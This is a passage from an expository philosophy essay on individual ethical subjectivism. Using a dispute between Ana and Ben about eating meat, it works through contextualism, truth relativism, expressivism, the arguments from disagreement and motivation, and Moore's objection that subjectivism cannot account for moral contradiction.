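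Some dependence on attitudes survives all these repairs. When the imagined Ana says "Cruelty is not wrong", her own code fixes what she means, and she speaks truly. The same would happen if Ana's code really changed over the next ten years. Contextualism allows today's Ana to deny that cruelty would thereby become right, but she has to add that her later self could truly say "Cruelty is not wrong", using the word for a different property. A critic may reply that the complaint was that nothing beyond Ana's attitudes makes her word "wrong" pick out needless suffering rather than whistling, and that a point about how to use "would" doesn't address this. A contextualist who is an individual subjectivist has to accept the complaint, since it is close to a statement of the view. Appealing to idealised attitudes would rule out changes that come from ignorance or muddle, but it wouldn't rule out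 Ana's change if someone could be well informed, coherent and cruel.

### Why "if" causes no trouble

Suppose Ana accepts that if lying is wrong, then getting her little brother to lie is wrong. Expressivists find this conditional sentence hard to explain, and it can also serve as a premise in an argument. If Ana also accepts that lying is wrong, she can validly conclude that getting her little brother to lie is wrong. A theory of moral language ought to explain why her argument is valid.

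Subjectivists can give the ordinary explanation of why Ana's argument is valid. On the simplest reading of "if", a conditional sentence is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So if both of Ana's premises are true, her conclusion must be true too. This holds whether "wrong" means "disapproved of by me", picks out some property such as causing needless suffering, or has to be assessed by a code, as long as the interpretation stays the same throughout. On contextualism, the interpretation may change if Ana supplies one premise and Ben the other. In the same way, if Ana says "I am tall" and Ben says "If I am tall, I can reach the shelf", it doesn't follow that either of them can reach it. Truth relativists avoid this problem because one person can assess both premises by the same code.

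Suppose Ana says that if lying is wrong, then getting her brother to lie is wrong. Simple subjectivism oddly makes this a claim about her attitudes, that if she disapproves of lying, she disapproves of getting her brother to lie. That might be false if she hates lying but has never thought about getting him to do it. The version of subjectivism that refers to her moral code does better, because a code can forbid things its owner has never considered.

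Expressivists need their own account. Dreier mentions a modest proposal, that to accept the conditional is to be prepared to infer its second half from its first. He then sets out a more ambitious one by Allan Gibbard, who holds that people express plans when they say what someone ought to do. Gibbard imagines a hyperplan, which settles what to do in every possible circumstance. Nobody has one, but we can represent Ana's unfinished plans by the set of all hyperplans that agree with what she has decided so far.

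Gibbard pairs these hyperplans with possible worlds and assigns each sentence the set of pairs compatible with it. "Mars is red" gets every pair whose world has a red Mars, whatever the plan. "Ana ought to keep her promise" gets the pairs whose plan includes keeping the promise in Ana's situation. Joining two sentences with "and" gives the pairs in both sets, and negating a sentence gives all the pairs outside its set. An argument is valid if every pair compatible with all its premises is compatible with its conclusion. "If" can then work in moral sentences in the usual way.

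Dreier shows that contextualism, truth relativism and Gibbard's theory have nearly identical formal structures. Each matches a moral sentence with something that yields an ordinary factual claim once we supply a code or a hyperplan. So the mathematics alone can't show which theory is right. Dreier illustrates a problem for expressivists with the belief that you ought to write an invitation by hand. Judith might lack this belief, think that you needn't write the invitation by hand, or think that you ought not to. Planning to write by hand, planning not to and having no plan are easy to tell apart, but thinking it optional doesn't seem to be any of these. For a subjectivist, thinking it optional is judging that the relevant code neither requires nor forbids writing by hand. Dreier argues that expressivists need an independent account of when one state of mind disagrees with another, which Gibbard's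 use of sets presupposes.

### What does truth relativism say about the meat?

Contextualists can name the property that Ana attributes to eating meat. Truth relativists have more difficulty, and Suikkanen considers several candidates. If the property were that of being forbidden by the speaker's code, Ana and Ben would be talking about different properties, and the view would be contextualism again. If it were an intrinsic feature of the act, the act would either have it or lack it, no matter who was assessing it. The property might instead be a special moral one that an act has relative to one code and lacks relative to another. But that comes close to non-naturalism, the belief in moral properties of a unique kind, which most relativists hoped to avoid.

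*Relativism about Truth Itself* (Wright 2008) offers a comparison that makes the idea of an unspecified property less mysterious. It is four o'clock only relative to a time zone, though the sentence "It is four o'clock" doesn't mention one. Perhaps an act is likewise wrong only relative to a moral code. But once we add the time zone, we have an ordinary fact about what time it is in Paris. If adding a code to "wrong" works the same way, we get an ordinary fact about what Ana's code forbids, which is not what a truth relativist wanted the claim to be about.

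Suikkanen thinks the most plausible option is to give up the idea that moral claims represent what the act is like. Truth relativists can use centred worlds instead. Dreier compares an ordinary possible world to a map in an atlas, and a centred world to a map with a "You are here" arrow. Someone could know every fact on the map without knowing where they are on it. On this proposal, the claim that eating meat is wrong is the set of centred worlds in which the person at the arrow has a code that forbids eating meat. When Ana believes the claim, she places herself among the people with such a code.

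This tells us what the claim is, but only by making Ana's belief more about her own position than about meat, which is uncomfortably close to simple subjectivism. But unlike in simple subjectivism, the claim doesn't mention Ana, so Ben can consider the same claim and reject it as false of his own position. It is less clear that he would be contradicting her, since they could both be right about their own positions.

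## Do lasting disagreement and failed arguments support it?

Knowing what "wrong" would mean if individual subjectivism were true gives nobody a reason to believe it. The reason people most often give is that some moral disputes never end. Ana and Ben might visit the same farms, read the same research on animal pain and find no mistake in each other's reasoning, and still disagree about eating meat. If no fact or argument could settle the matter, perhaps each of them is right relative to their own code. The argument runs as follows:

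1. Some moral disputes would continue even if both sides knew all the relevant non-moral facts and reasoned well.
2. Objectivists explain this badly, because people who are well placed to discover a truth usually come to agree about it.
3. Individual subjectivists explain it well, because people have different codes and there is no further moral truth to discover.
4. So individual subjectivism is probably true.

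Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A doctor makes one when she infers from a rash and a fever that a child has measles. The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, and the doctor should reconsider if another illness would produce the same symptoms.

Much of the modern debate goes back to a short passage J. L. Mackie published in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) examines closely. Mackie started from the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and social classes. He thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this explanation more plausible than the hypothesis that everyone is trying to perceive objective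 values and most people perceive them badly.

### Do moral disputes survive shared facts?

Many moral disputes are partly about something other than values. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about whether it deters murderers. A dispute about abortion may depend on whether a fetus has a soul, and people's views on taxing the rich may depend a good deal on whether they are rich themselves. Sometimes people share a value but apply it differently. Suikkanen retells a story from Herodotus, in which the Greeks burned the bodies of their dead fathers and the Callatians ate theirs. Both peoples were trying to show respect, though the story is often cited in support of relativism.

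The first premise therefore requires that some disputes would remain after we removed ignorance, bias and confusion. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, looked for one among the Hopi of Arizona, whom he visited and questioned for his book *Hopi Ethics* (1954). He learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that adults did not object. Brandt then looked for a factual belief that might explain why the Hopi and white Americans differed about this, such as that animals feel no pain. He found none, and concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes.

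A visitor would find it hard to be sure of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worries that anthropologists bring preconceptions and that self-deception and weakness of will can hide what people really value. Hopi adults might have thought the game was wrong but too trivial to stop.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) relied on more controlled studies, which Fitzpatrick describes and criticises in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014). The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen surveyed white Americans about violence and found that Southerners were more likely than Northerners to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified" and to disapprove of a man who did not respond violently. They also approached employers about fictitious job applicants with criminal convictions. One applicant had accidentally killed a man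 in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family was desperate for money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

In another study, then unpublished, Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. In the story, a mob will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish someone at once. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups gave much the same answers when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

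These cases are hard to explain in the usual ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Doris and his co-authors argue that Northerners and Southerners agree about what counts as an insult and differ about how a man should respond to one. Southerners don't seem to be making exceptions for themselves either, since they would apply the code of honour to anyone in the same position. Calling them irrational would also beg the question unless there were evidence for it besides their opinions about honour.

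Critics doubt that the honour studies reveal a moral disagreement. Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, suggest that Southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence, or may think it somewhat less bad. Fraser and Hauser prefer a study by Hauser and Linda Abarbanell in the Mexican state of Chiapas. Most people think causing a harm is worse than letting the same harm happen. Urban Mayans and Western internet users judged this way, but rural Mayans who lived nearby did not. In 2016 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues reported a similar contrast across ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. Whether someone had acted intentionally greatly affected people's moral judgements in some societies, including both Western ones, but had little or no effect in others.

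Fitzpatrick's main objection applies to all of these studies. Many objectivists think that good moral reasoning requires reflective equilibrium, which means revising our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. People who answer a survey usually haven't done this. Fitzpatrick cites psychological research suggesting that most moral judgements are quick and automatic. For example, people often immediately condemn consensual incest between siblings but can't give a principle that explains why it is wrong. So the students who disagreed about framing the innocent man might have agreed if they had thought about it for longer. The Chinese students tended to blame the mob for the man's punishment, which suggests that they already shared the other students' concern for his liberty.

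Doris and his co-authors reply that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts that Southerners would change their minds. But nobody has tested whether such disagreements would last through years of careful reflection, and philosophers describe reflective equilibrium so vaguely that it would be hard to tell when someone had reached it. The studies make it likely that people can agree on the facts of a case and still judge it differently, but they give much weaker support to the claim that people would still disagree after reasoning well.

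Leiter thinks that disagreement among moral philosophers is better evidence, because utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an action right after spending their lives reasoning about these questions and learning one another's arguments. This evidence is also more useful to an individual subjectivist, because the surveys compare groups, while two philosophers can disagree even if they grew up in the same town and work in the same department. Derek Parfit replied that people have pursued secular ethics for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

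People also agree on many moral questions. Many otherwise different societies forbid lying, stealing and killing, and versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucius's *Analects* and in Buddhist texts. Individual subjectivists can accept this, because people with similar needs tend to develop similar codes. But they can't argue from moral disagreement as though every moral question were like the one about meat.

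### Would objectivists expect more agreement?

The second premise assumes that if there are objective moral truths, people can discover them. Objectivists could deny this and say, for example, that we can never know whether eating meat is wrong. Few of them want to, because a morality that nobody could know would be of little use. They usually make the more modest claim that people can know some moral truths in favourable conditions. This is compatible with a lot of disagreement, both among people in unfavourable conditions and about unusually hard questions.

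They can also allow that some moral questions have no determinate answer, just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. Don Loeb and others object that if a question were vague in this way, competent people should notice and stop being confident about it. But in the disputes that most need explaining, competent people on both sides are confident.

It isn't clear how much disagreement objectivists should expect. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, argues that mind-independent moral facts would lead to a lot of moral disagreement, and that because we find little, there are no such facts. Defenders of the argument from disagreement also reject objective moral facts, but they think such facts would lead to little disagreement. Objectivism doesn't predict any particular amount of disagreement until someone says how easy moral truths would be to discover, so the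 second premise is hard to assess.

Suikkanen reports that many people also find the objectivist's explanation smug, because objectivists seem to have to say that some societies are better than others at moral inquiry, and the better ones usually turn out to be their own. But objectivists don't have to think their own society got things right. Ana could think that there is an objective truth about eating meat and that nearly everyone she knows, including her, has been wrong about it for most of their lives.

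### The same evidence supports rival views

Even if the first two premises are true, the third is not enough, because several other views explain lasting disagreement about as well as individual subjectivism does.

Mackie himself was an error theorist. According to Mizzoni's *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, he accepted that ordinary moral judgements presuppose objective values but held that these values are mythical. If so, Ana and Ben go on disagreeing because each is trying to describe something that doesn't exist. Sceptics can say there is a truth about eating meat but neither of them knows it. Sarah McGrath (2008), for example, argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. Expressivists can say that Ana and Ben have conflicting attitudes and that neither is describing anything.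 Cultural relativists can also use the evidence, because the ways of life in Mackie's explanation belong to societies.

Even objectivists could accept part of Mackie's explanation. People might approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, whether or not monogamy is objectively good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement concludes that his hypothesis doesn't count directly against moral facts. At most it shows that we can explain people's moral opinions without mentioning such facts, which removes one reason to believe the facts exist.

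Subjectivists and error theorists disagree about what ordinary people mean. Researchers have studied this by describing two people who disagree about a moral issue and asking participants whether at most one of them could be correct. Many say yes, as Mackie would expect, but a significant number say no. Participants are more likely to say yes about robbery than about abortion, and more likely to say yes if the two people share a culture than if they come from very different ones. This last result is hard for individual subjectivists to explain, because their view implies that Ana and Ben can both be right even if they are neighbours. If the result shows that ordinary people are relativists of some kind, they seem closer to cultural relativism than to individual subjectivism.

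Some philosophers have tried to derive relativism from disagreement using a theory of charitable interpretation, on which we should normally interpret people's words so that most of what they say is true. On this view, if Ana and Ben apply "wrong" to very different things, we should conclude that they use it for different properties. Dogramaci (2021) criticises arguments of this kind by Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street, and defends the commonsense view that there are moral facts. The theory of interpretation is also controversial. Richard Boyd, an objectivist, thinks that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word, which allows a speaker to be wrong about many cases. Donald Davidson accepted charitable interpretation but concluded from it that people can't disagree very extensively about morality.

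Lasting disagreement is at best evidence against objectivism. To reach individual subjectivism, we also need reasons to think that moral judgements are sometimes true and that their truth depends on individuals rather than groups. The argument from conflicting group memberships addresses only the second claim.

### What happens when an argument runs out?

Another argument for subjectivism starts from the difficulty of proving a moral claim to someone who rejects its premises. Suppose Ana argues that causing needless suffering is wrong, that eating meat causes needless suffering, and that eating meat is therefore wrong. Ben accepts that the argument is valid and that animals suffer, but he denies that causing needless suffering to animals is wrong. If Ana defends her premise by saying that species is morally irrelevant, he can deny that too. He can do this without contradicting himself, whatever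 facts about animals she adds. Eventually Ana has to rely on a moral premise that she accepts and he doesn't. A subjectivist might conclude that the premise is true only for people who accept it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* extends the point to every argument. Yudkowsky considers all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that every such mind accepts a given argument has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. The claim could still be true, but Yudkowsky also describes how to build a mind that isn't persuaded. A mind is a physical system, so when it accepts an argument, something physical happens in it, such as a transistor outputting +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts. Yudkowsky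 concludes that compulsion is a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments themselves.

If the lack of a universally compelling argument made morality subjective, logic and science would be subjective too. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts "A" and "if A, then B" but refuses to accept B. Achilles adds the premise that if both of these are true, B must be true. The tortoise accepts that too but still refuses B, and it won't draw the conclusion however many premises Achilles adds.

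In Yudkowsky's example about learning from experience, you draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next ball is red at (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of red balls so far and n is the number of draws. Here that is 5/7. Another mind could see the same five balls, apply the laws of probability correctly and arrive at 2/7, because it started with different assumptions about the barrel. We don't normally conclude from this that the contents of the barrel are a matter of personal opinion. Yudkowsky concludes that objectivity, whatever it is, can't depend on persuading every possible mind.

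Subjectivists can retreat to a more modest claim. Perhaps what matters is that moral arguments fail to persuade some people who reason well, whereas good arguments in logic and science persuade all of them. The tortoise reasons badly, and a mind that expected the future to be unlike the past would keep failing to get what it wanted. But Ben may reason perfectly well and succeed in everything he does.

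Objectivists can ask what "reasoning well" includes. If it covers only logic, a mind that refuses to learn from experience may reason well too, since it need not contradict itself. If it also covers sensible starting assumptions, they may say that giving no weight to an animal's pain is a bad one. Kant went further and argued that practical reason alone commits everyone to a fundamental moral principle. If he was right, Ben could be irrational even though his beliefs are consistent and his plans work. Relativists reply that whether Kant was right has been as hard to settle as the moral disputes his principle was supposed to resolve.

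William Tolhurst (1987) gave a more formal version of the worry. He assumed that if Ana's belief is justified, nobody could be like her in every way that matters to knowledge and still believe the opposite. But whatever moral belief Ana holds, it seems that someone could share all her non-moral beliefs, reason as well as she does and still reject it. If so, no moral belief is justified, at least if moral beliefs are about objective facts. Tolhurst thought the argument inconclusive. Objectivists might claim that people have a special ability to recognise moral truths, though they would have to explain what it is. Or they might deny his assumption, because two people may sometimes reasonably believe different things on the same evidence.

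Ana's failure to persuade Ben shows that she can't prove a moral claim to someone who rejects all her moral premises. It doesn't show that her premises are untrue, or that accepting them makes them true.

### Does motivation support the view?

Moral judgements normally move the people who make them. If Ana decides that eating meat is wrong, we expect her to stop, or at least to feel reluctant. Sinclair, in *Ethical Subjectivism and Expressivism*, explains why this is puzzling. Believing that the Netherlands is flat gives me no guidance about what to do, and believing that there is chocolate in the fridge sends me there only if I want chocolate. If moral judgements were beliefs about objective facts, it seems they too would move us only when combined with a desire.

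Simple subjectivists can easily explain why moral judgements usually come with motivation. If Ana's judgement that eating meat is wrong is a belief that she disapproves of it, she will usually have a motive to avoid it when she makes the judgement, because people generally know what they disapprove of.

James Dreier found a difficulty with this in 1990. People are sometimes wrong about their own attitudes. Suppose Ana has read a great deal about animal welfare and sincerely believes that she disapproves of eating meat, but she doesn't. She eats it without reluctance or guilt and never thinks worse of others for eating it. On simple subjectivism, she judges that eating meat is wrong, but her judgement is false because she lacks the disapproval that was supposed to motivate her. Yet false moral judgements normally motivate people as much as true ones do. Simple subjectivism therefore explains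 how Ana's moral judgements motivate her when they are true, but not when they are false.

Dreier's alternative, contextualism, avoids this problem. Suppose Ana's moral code condemns needless suffering, and she judges that shearing sheep is wrong because she mistakenly believes it causes such suffering. Her judgement is false, but it will still motivate her because she opposes needless suffering. Expressivists can explain this even more simply, because on their view the judgement is itself an attitude. The argument from motivation may therefore support expressivism more than subjectivism.

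Objectivists can explain the connection too. If most people want to do what is right, then a new belief about what is right will usually change what they want to do, much as a new belief about where the chocolate is changes where someone who wants chocolate will go. Some relativists agree that moral judgements can apply to people whom they don't motivate. Wong, for example, rejects the idea that a moral obligation must come with a motive.

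Sinclair adds that emotions seem to influence moral judgements. He cites an experiment in which people who sat at a filthy desk were more likely to make strong moral judgements. But even if disgust makes people more severe, it doesn't follow that their judgements are about disgust, just as a judge's verdicts wouldn't be reports of her hunger if hunger made her more severe.

### Does subjectivism need fewer things to exist?

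Subjectivism is also attractive because it requires us to believe in few kinds of things. Sinclair points out that subjectivists and expressivists need only the natural world, our reactions to it and what we do with those reactions, all of which any scientific account of human beings will already include. Many objectivists also believe in moral properties that no science could discover. If attitudes can explain everything these properties were supposed to explain, we have little reason to believe in the properties.

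This counts against only some objectivists. Boyd thinks goodness is a natural property, so he doesn't have to add anything to the scientist's list. Error theorists need fewer things than subjectivists, since they accept no moral facts. A short list is an advantage only if the theory can explain what needs explaining. If that includes how Ana's whole code could be mistaken, her attitudes may not be enough to explain it.

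### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) begins from the fact that evolution has strongly influenced what people value. For example, our ancestors were more likely to leave descendants if they cared for their children, which helps explain why almost everyone thinks parents should. Street asks how this influence relates to the objective truths her opponents believe in.

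Moral realists might say that natural selection's influence on our values is unrelated to moral truths. In that case, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs were mostly true. Street compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. Or realists might say that natural selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not any moral truth required them to care. She concludes that what is valuable depends on our attitudes.

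David Enoch and others have replied that evolution could have led us towards the truth without selecting for an ability to recognise it. Evolution makes creatures value things that help them survive, so if survival is generally good, they will value many things that really are good. Street answers that they are assuming survival is good, which evolution would have led us to think whether or not it was true. Objectivists can respond that we can't defend any of our ways of forming beliefs without relying on some of them. We can't check our eyesight, for instance, without using our senses. The main point still in dispute is whether that comparison is fair.

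Even if Street is right, her argument isn't enough to establish individual subjectivism. Evolution best explains the attitudes that human beings share, and those attitudes would make the same moral judgements true for almost everyone. An individual subjectivist also has to show that people's moral codes differ in ways that matter, which again requires the evidence of disagreement.

### Does the argument refute itself?

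Philosophers have long disagreed about subjectivism, and they seem no closer to agreement than Ana and Ben are about meat. If lasting disagreement shows that there is no objective truth about meat, it seems also to show that there is none about subjectivism. Russ Shafer-Landau argues more broadly that if this sort of disagreement were enough, there would be no objective truth about free will or the nature of numbers either, which he finds implausible.

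A subjectivist could accept the conclusion and say that subjectivism is true only relative to some philosophical standards. This is consistent, but it leaves her with no argument to offer an objectivist with different standards. Most subjectivists would do better to deny that the two cases are alike.

Whether an argument from disagreement undermines itself depends on how it is made. If Ana relies on a general rule that there is no objective truth wherever well-informed people disagree, her argument undermines itself, because some well-informed people reject subjectivism. If the rule is instead that nobody is justified in believing what such people dispute, subjectivism might still be true, but Ana couldn't justifiably believe it. She needs neither rule if she argues that subjectivism is the best explanation of moral disagreement. She can then say that philosophers disagree about subjectivism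 because the question is difficult, and that people disagree about meat because their codes differ.

An objectivist will then ask why ethics can't be difficult too. To answer, Ana has to point to something about moral disputes that is missing from disputes about metaethics, and the obvious candidate is motivation. People's judgements about meat are closely connected with what they eat and whom they blame, while a philosopher can change her mind about subjectivism and live exactly as before. If that difference is real, Ana has a reason to explain moral disagreement by people's attitudes without explaining all disagreement that way. But the argument from disagreement then depends on the argument from motivation, which expressivists can use at least as well as she can.

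## Can two people disagree if each is right by their own code?

Individual subjectivists cite disputes like Ana and Ben's as evidence for their view, and explain them by saying that each person is right by their own code. But if Ana and Ben are both right, it isn't obvious that they disagree at all. A subjectivist who concludes that they don't is denying the disagreement she set out to explain.

### Moore's objection

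The classic statement of the problem comes from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore (1912), in *Ethics*, considers the view that a person who calls an action right or wrong is only saying that they have a certain feeling towards it. Suppose one man says "I like sugar" and another answers "I don't like sugar". They aren't contradicting each other, since the first may really like sugar and the second may really not. If simple subjectivism is true, Ana and Ben are in the same position. Ana reports that she disapproves of eating meat, Ben reports that he doesn't, and both reports are true. Moore's argument is then short:

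1. If simple subjectivism is true, nobody who calls an action wrong ever contradicts somebody who says it is not wrong.
2. People sometimes do contradict each other about whether an action is wrong.
3. So simple subjectivism is false.

Moore treats the second premise as a factual claim about what goes on in people's minds when they make moral judgements. He needs only some moral disputes to be real contradictions, even if many others turn out to be misunderstandings.

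Suikkanen points out that if simple subjectivism were true, Ben could sensibly say to Ana, "What you say is true, but eating meat isn't wrong." He would be granting that she disapproves of eating meat and adding that he doesn't. But anyone who heard this would think that Ben had contradicted himself.

Moore allowed that Ana might judge eating meat to be wrong only because she has a feeling against it, but he denied that her judgement is about that feeling. If the feeling merely causes her judgement, she can have the feeling and still judge falsely, but if her judgement is that she has the feeling, then having it is enough to make her right. Moore also allowed that everything people disapprove of might in fact be wrong. But since "wrong" doesn't mean "disapproved of", he thought it would be a curious coincidence if the two always went together.

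A similar view is that "Eating meat is wrong" means "I think eating meat is wrong". People seem to suggest this when they say, "What you really mean is that you *think* it's wrong." Moore also objected that this view leads to a regress. If believing that eating meat is wrong is the same as believing that I believe it is wrong, then this second belief must be about another belief that it is wrong, and so on forever, so we never reach anything that I believe. Moore suspected that people were confusing what a speaker means with what she expresses. When Ana says that it's raining, she shows that she thinks so, but she is talking about the weather. The same could be true when she says that eating meat is wrong.

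Cultural relativists face Moore's objection only for disputes between societies. For individual subjectivists, it applies to every pair of people.

### Does contextualism avoid it?

On contextualism, "wrong" refers to different properties under Ana's code and Ben's. Ana is saying that eating meat causes needless suffering, and Ben is saying that it doesn't cause needless suffering to human beings. Someone could consistently believe both, so Moore's objection seems to work here too.

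Dreier accepts that his own contextualism has the problem. He compares the dispute to one person saying "I live in Colorado" and another saying "I do not live in Colorado". The sentences look like opposites, but nobody would call this a disagreement.

Reporting the dispute is also difficult. Dreier imagines phoning his wife to ask where her tax form is. She says she is sure it's not "here", where she is, and he replies that it must then be "here", where he is. He can't sum this up by saying "I think the form is here, but she thinks it's not here", because when he says "here" he means where he is, and his wife doesn't deny that the form is there. If "wrong" works like "here", Ben can't describe his dispute with Ana in the most natural way, by saying "Ana thinks eating meat is wrong, and I think it isn't." As he uses the word "wrong", he would be saying that Ana believes eating meat causes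 needless suffering to human beings.

Contextualists have a partial defence. Two people in different chairs can disagree about whether the keys are "here" if they are both talking about the room. Similarly, two people with different codes might use "wrong" for something on which their codes overlap. If Ana and Ben both condemn deceiving customers but argue about whether a shopkeeper's trick was wrong, they are probably disagreeing about whether the trick deceived anyone. This explains how people can disagree in many everyday disputes. It doesn't explain how they can disagree in a dispute about eating meat where their codes themselves differ, and subjectivists use disputes of that sort to support their view.

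### A clash of attitudes

Many contextualists look for the disagreement outside what Ana and Ben say. They borrow the idea from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. In one of Stevenson's examples, which Dreier repeats, a friend says "Let's go to the cinema tonight" and another says "No, let's go to the symphony." The friends may agree about what is showing, what it costs and who is playing, but they still disagree because they favour different things and can't do both together.

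As Suikkanen sets out the reply, Ana and Ben may be attributing different properties to eating meat, but their moral judgements also come with motives. Ana is against eating meat and Ben is not. These attitudes really do conflict, and people notice the conflict but mistake it for a disagreement about the facts. Velleman similarly holds in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that two peoples with different customs may have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women, though there is no single claim that one affirms and the other denies.

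It is hard to say what makes a disagreement in attitude more than a difference in attitude. One suggestion is that attitudes disagree when they lead people to get in each other's way. If you want to spend our money on saving whales and I want to spend it on something else, we can't both succeed. Dreier responds with a case in which you and I both have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller left. You think that people ought to put up with pain, and I think that they ought to take medicine. We plainly disagree, but we don't get in each other's way, since you leave the dose and I take it. If we *agreed* that everyone ought to take medicine, we would get in each other's way, because we would both want the last dose. So getting in each other's way is neither necessary nor sufficient for disagreement.

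A subjectivist can answer that a moral code also disposes its owner to blame people. If you think people ought to put up with pain, and aren't just describing your own policy, you will think less of me for taking medicine to relieve mine. We then have opposed attitudes to the same act, even if it suits us both. That looks like a disagreement. If one person prefers soup and another salad, they don't disagree in this way, because neither minds what the other eats.

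Dreier prefers a test based on coherence. Suppose you would rather take the last dumpling than leave it, but would also rather be polite than rude, and you then realise that taking it would be rude. Your preferences are now incoherent, and you have to change one of them. Dreier suggests that two people's attitudes disagree when one person couldn't hold both without this kind of incoherence. Ana can't add Ben's attitude to meat to her own without changing her mind, but she could have his headache without changing her mind about anything. Dreier presents this as a direction for a theory, not a finished one. The test may count too many differences as disagreements. A person can't coherently prefer both soup to salad and salad to soup, yet few people would say that diners who order differently disagree in the way Ana and Ben do.

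Even a good theory of clashing attitudes doesn't fully answer Moore's objection that one person sometimes denies the very thing another asserts. Ben opposes Ana's attitude, but he also says "No, that's not true." Stevenson's answer was that someone who says "That's true" is in effect repeating the other person's remark, and so expressing an attitude that agrees with theirs. By the same reasoning, Ben's "That's not true" would express an opposing attitude. But on this account "true" no longer means that Ana has got something right, and individual subjectivists say that she has. They would need one sense of "true" for saying that Ana is right by her own code and another for her argument with Ben at dinner.

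This reply also explains the dispute entirely through Ana and Ben's attitudes, without using the properties they attribute to meat. An expressivist can explain it the same way with fewer assumptions. So a subjectivist who relies on Stevenson should have another reason for keeping truth-conditions, such as that they make "if" easy to explain.

### An argument about how to use a word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell proposed another reply in 2013. *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Sodoma 2021) develops it on behalf of relativists, using a dispute about eating animals as an example.

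The idea comes from an observation by the linguist Chris Barker. If I say "Feynman is tall", I am usually telling you about his height. But if he is standing in front of us and we can both see how tall he is, I can only be telling you how tall someone has to be, around here, to count as tall. If you then say "No, he isn't", we are disagreeing about where that line is, or should be, rather than about his height. Plunkett and Sundell use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for this kind of indirect argument about how people should use a word.

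Such arguments needn't be trivial. Two people cooking together may argue about whether the chilli is spicy, and people who share an office may argue about whether the room is cold. Plunkett and Sundell also discuss a dispute about whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker uses the United Nations definition and the other uses one from the US Department of Justice, so each says something true by their own definition. But the choice of definition matters a great deal, because we treat torturers differently from other people.

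Sodoma applies this to morality. Taken literally, Ana's and Ben's sentences are compatible. But in saying them, Ana also recommends that people apply "wrong" according to a standard that forbids eating meat, and Ben recommends a standard that permits it. These recommendations conflict, and they are worth arguing about because we use the word "wrong" in deciding how to treat others, what to hold them responsible for and how to live.

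Ana would probably object that she is arguing about animals, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can use a language well while having mistaken theories about it, and that people resist this description because they assume arguments about words are unimportant. Sodoma adds that relativists need this description only for moral disputes between members of communities with different standards.

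That last point doesn't help an individual subjectivist much, because Sodoma limits her argument to relativism about groups. Two people from the same community usually share a standard, so they can contradict each other in the ordinary way. If standards belong to individuals, any two neighbours whose codes differ on a question are in the same position as her strangers. Much moral argument, including within families, would then be about a word.

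The view that Ana and Ben are disputing how to use "wrong" faces a more serious difficulty. Suppose Ben agrees to apply the word to everything that Ana's standard forbids, including eating meat, but keeps eating it. If the dispute was about how to use "wrong", Ana has won, yet she won't feel that she has won anything. The natural reply is that Ben hasn't given way, because using "wrong" properly means letting it guide what you do and whom you blame. That seems right, but it means that Ana wanted Ben to change his attitudes and not his vocabulary, which brings us back to Stevenson's view.

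### One claim and two codes

Truth relativists promise to do better, because on their view Ana accepts and Ben rejects the same claim. It is true relative to her code and false relative to his, so neither is mistaken. Max Kölbel calls this a faultless disagreement. He adds a rule that nobody should believe a claim that isn't true relative to their own perspective. Ben therefore can't believe what Ana said without changing his mind, whereas on contextualism he could add it to his other beliefs.

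Dreier doubts that two people disagree whenever one accepts a claim and the other rejects it. He takes an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. Egan is in Canberra and correctly thinks "Sydney is nearby," while you are in Boston and correctly think "Sydney is not nearby." We could treat "Sydney is nearby" as a single claim, true relative to Canberra and false relative to Boston, which Egan accepts and you reject. But you and Egan don't disagree about anything, because you both know where Sydney is and where each of you is.

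John MacFarlane, himself a truth relativist, makes the same point about time. He considers the claim that Joe is sitting, with no time specified. If you accept this claim at two o'clock and I reject the same claim at three, we don't disagree, because you were concerned with Joe's position at two and I with his position at three.

Ragnar Francén, whom Dreier quotes, applied this to morality in 2008. We can work it through for Ana and Ben:

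1. Ana accepts the claim that eating meat is wrong, and Ben rejects it.
2. Ana's acceptance is correct if the claim is true relative to her code, and Ben's rejection is correct if the claim is false relative to his.
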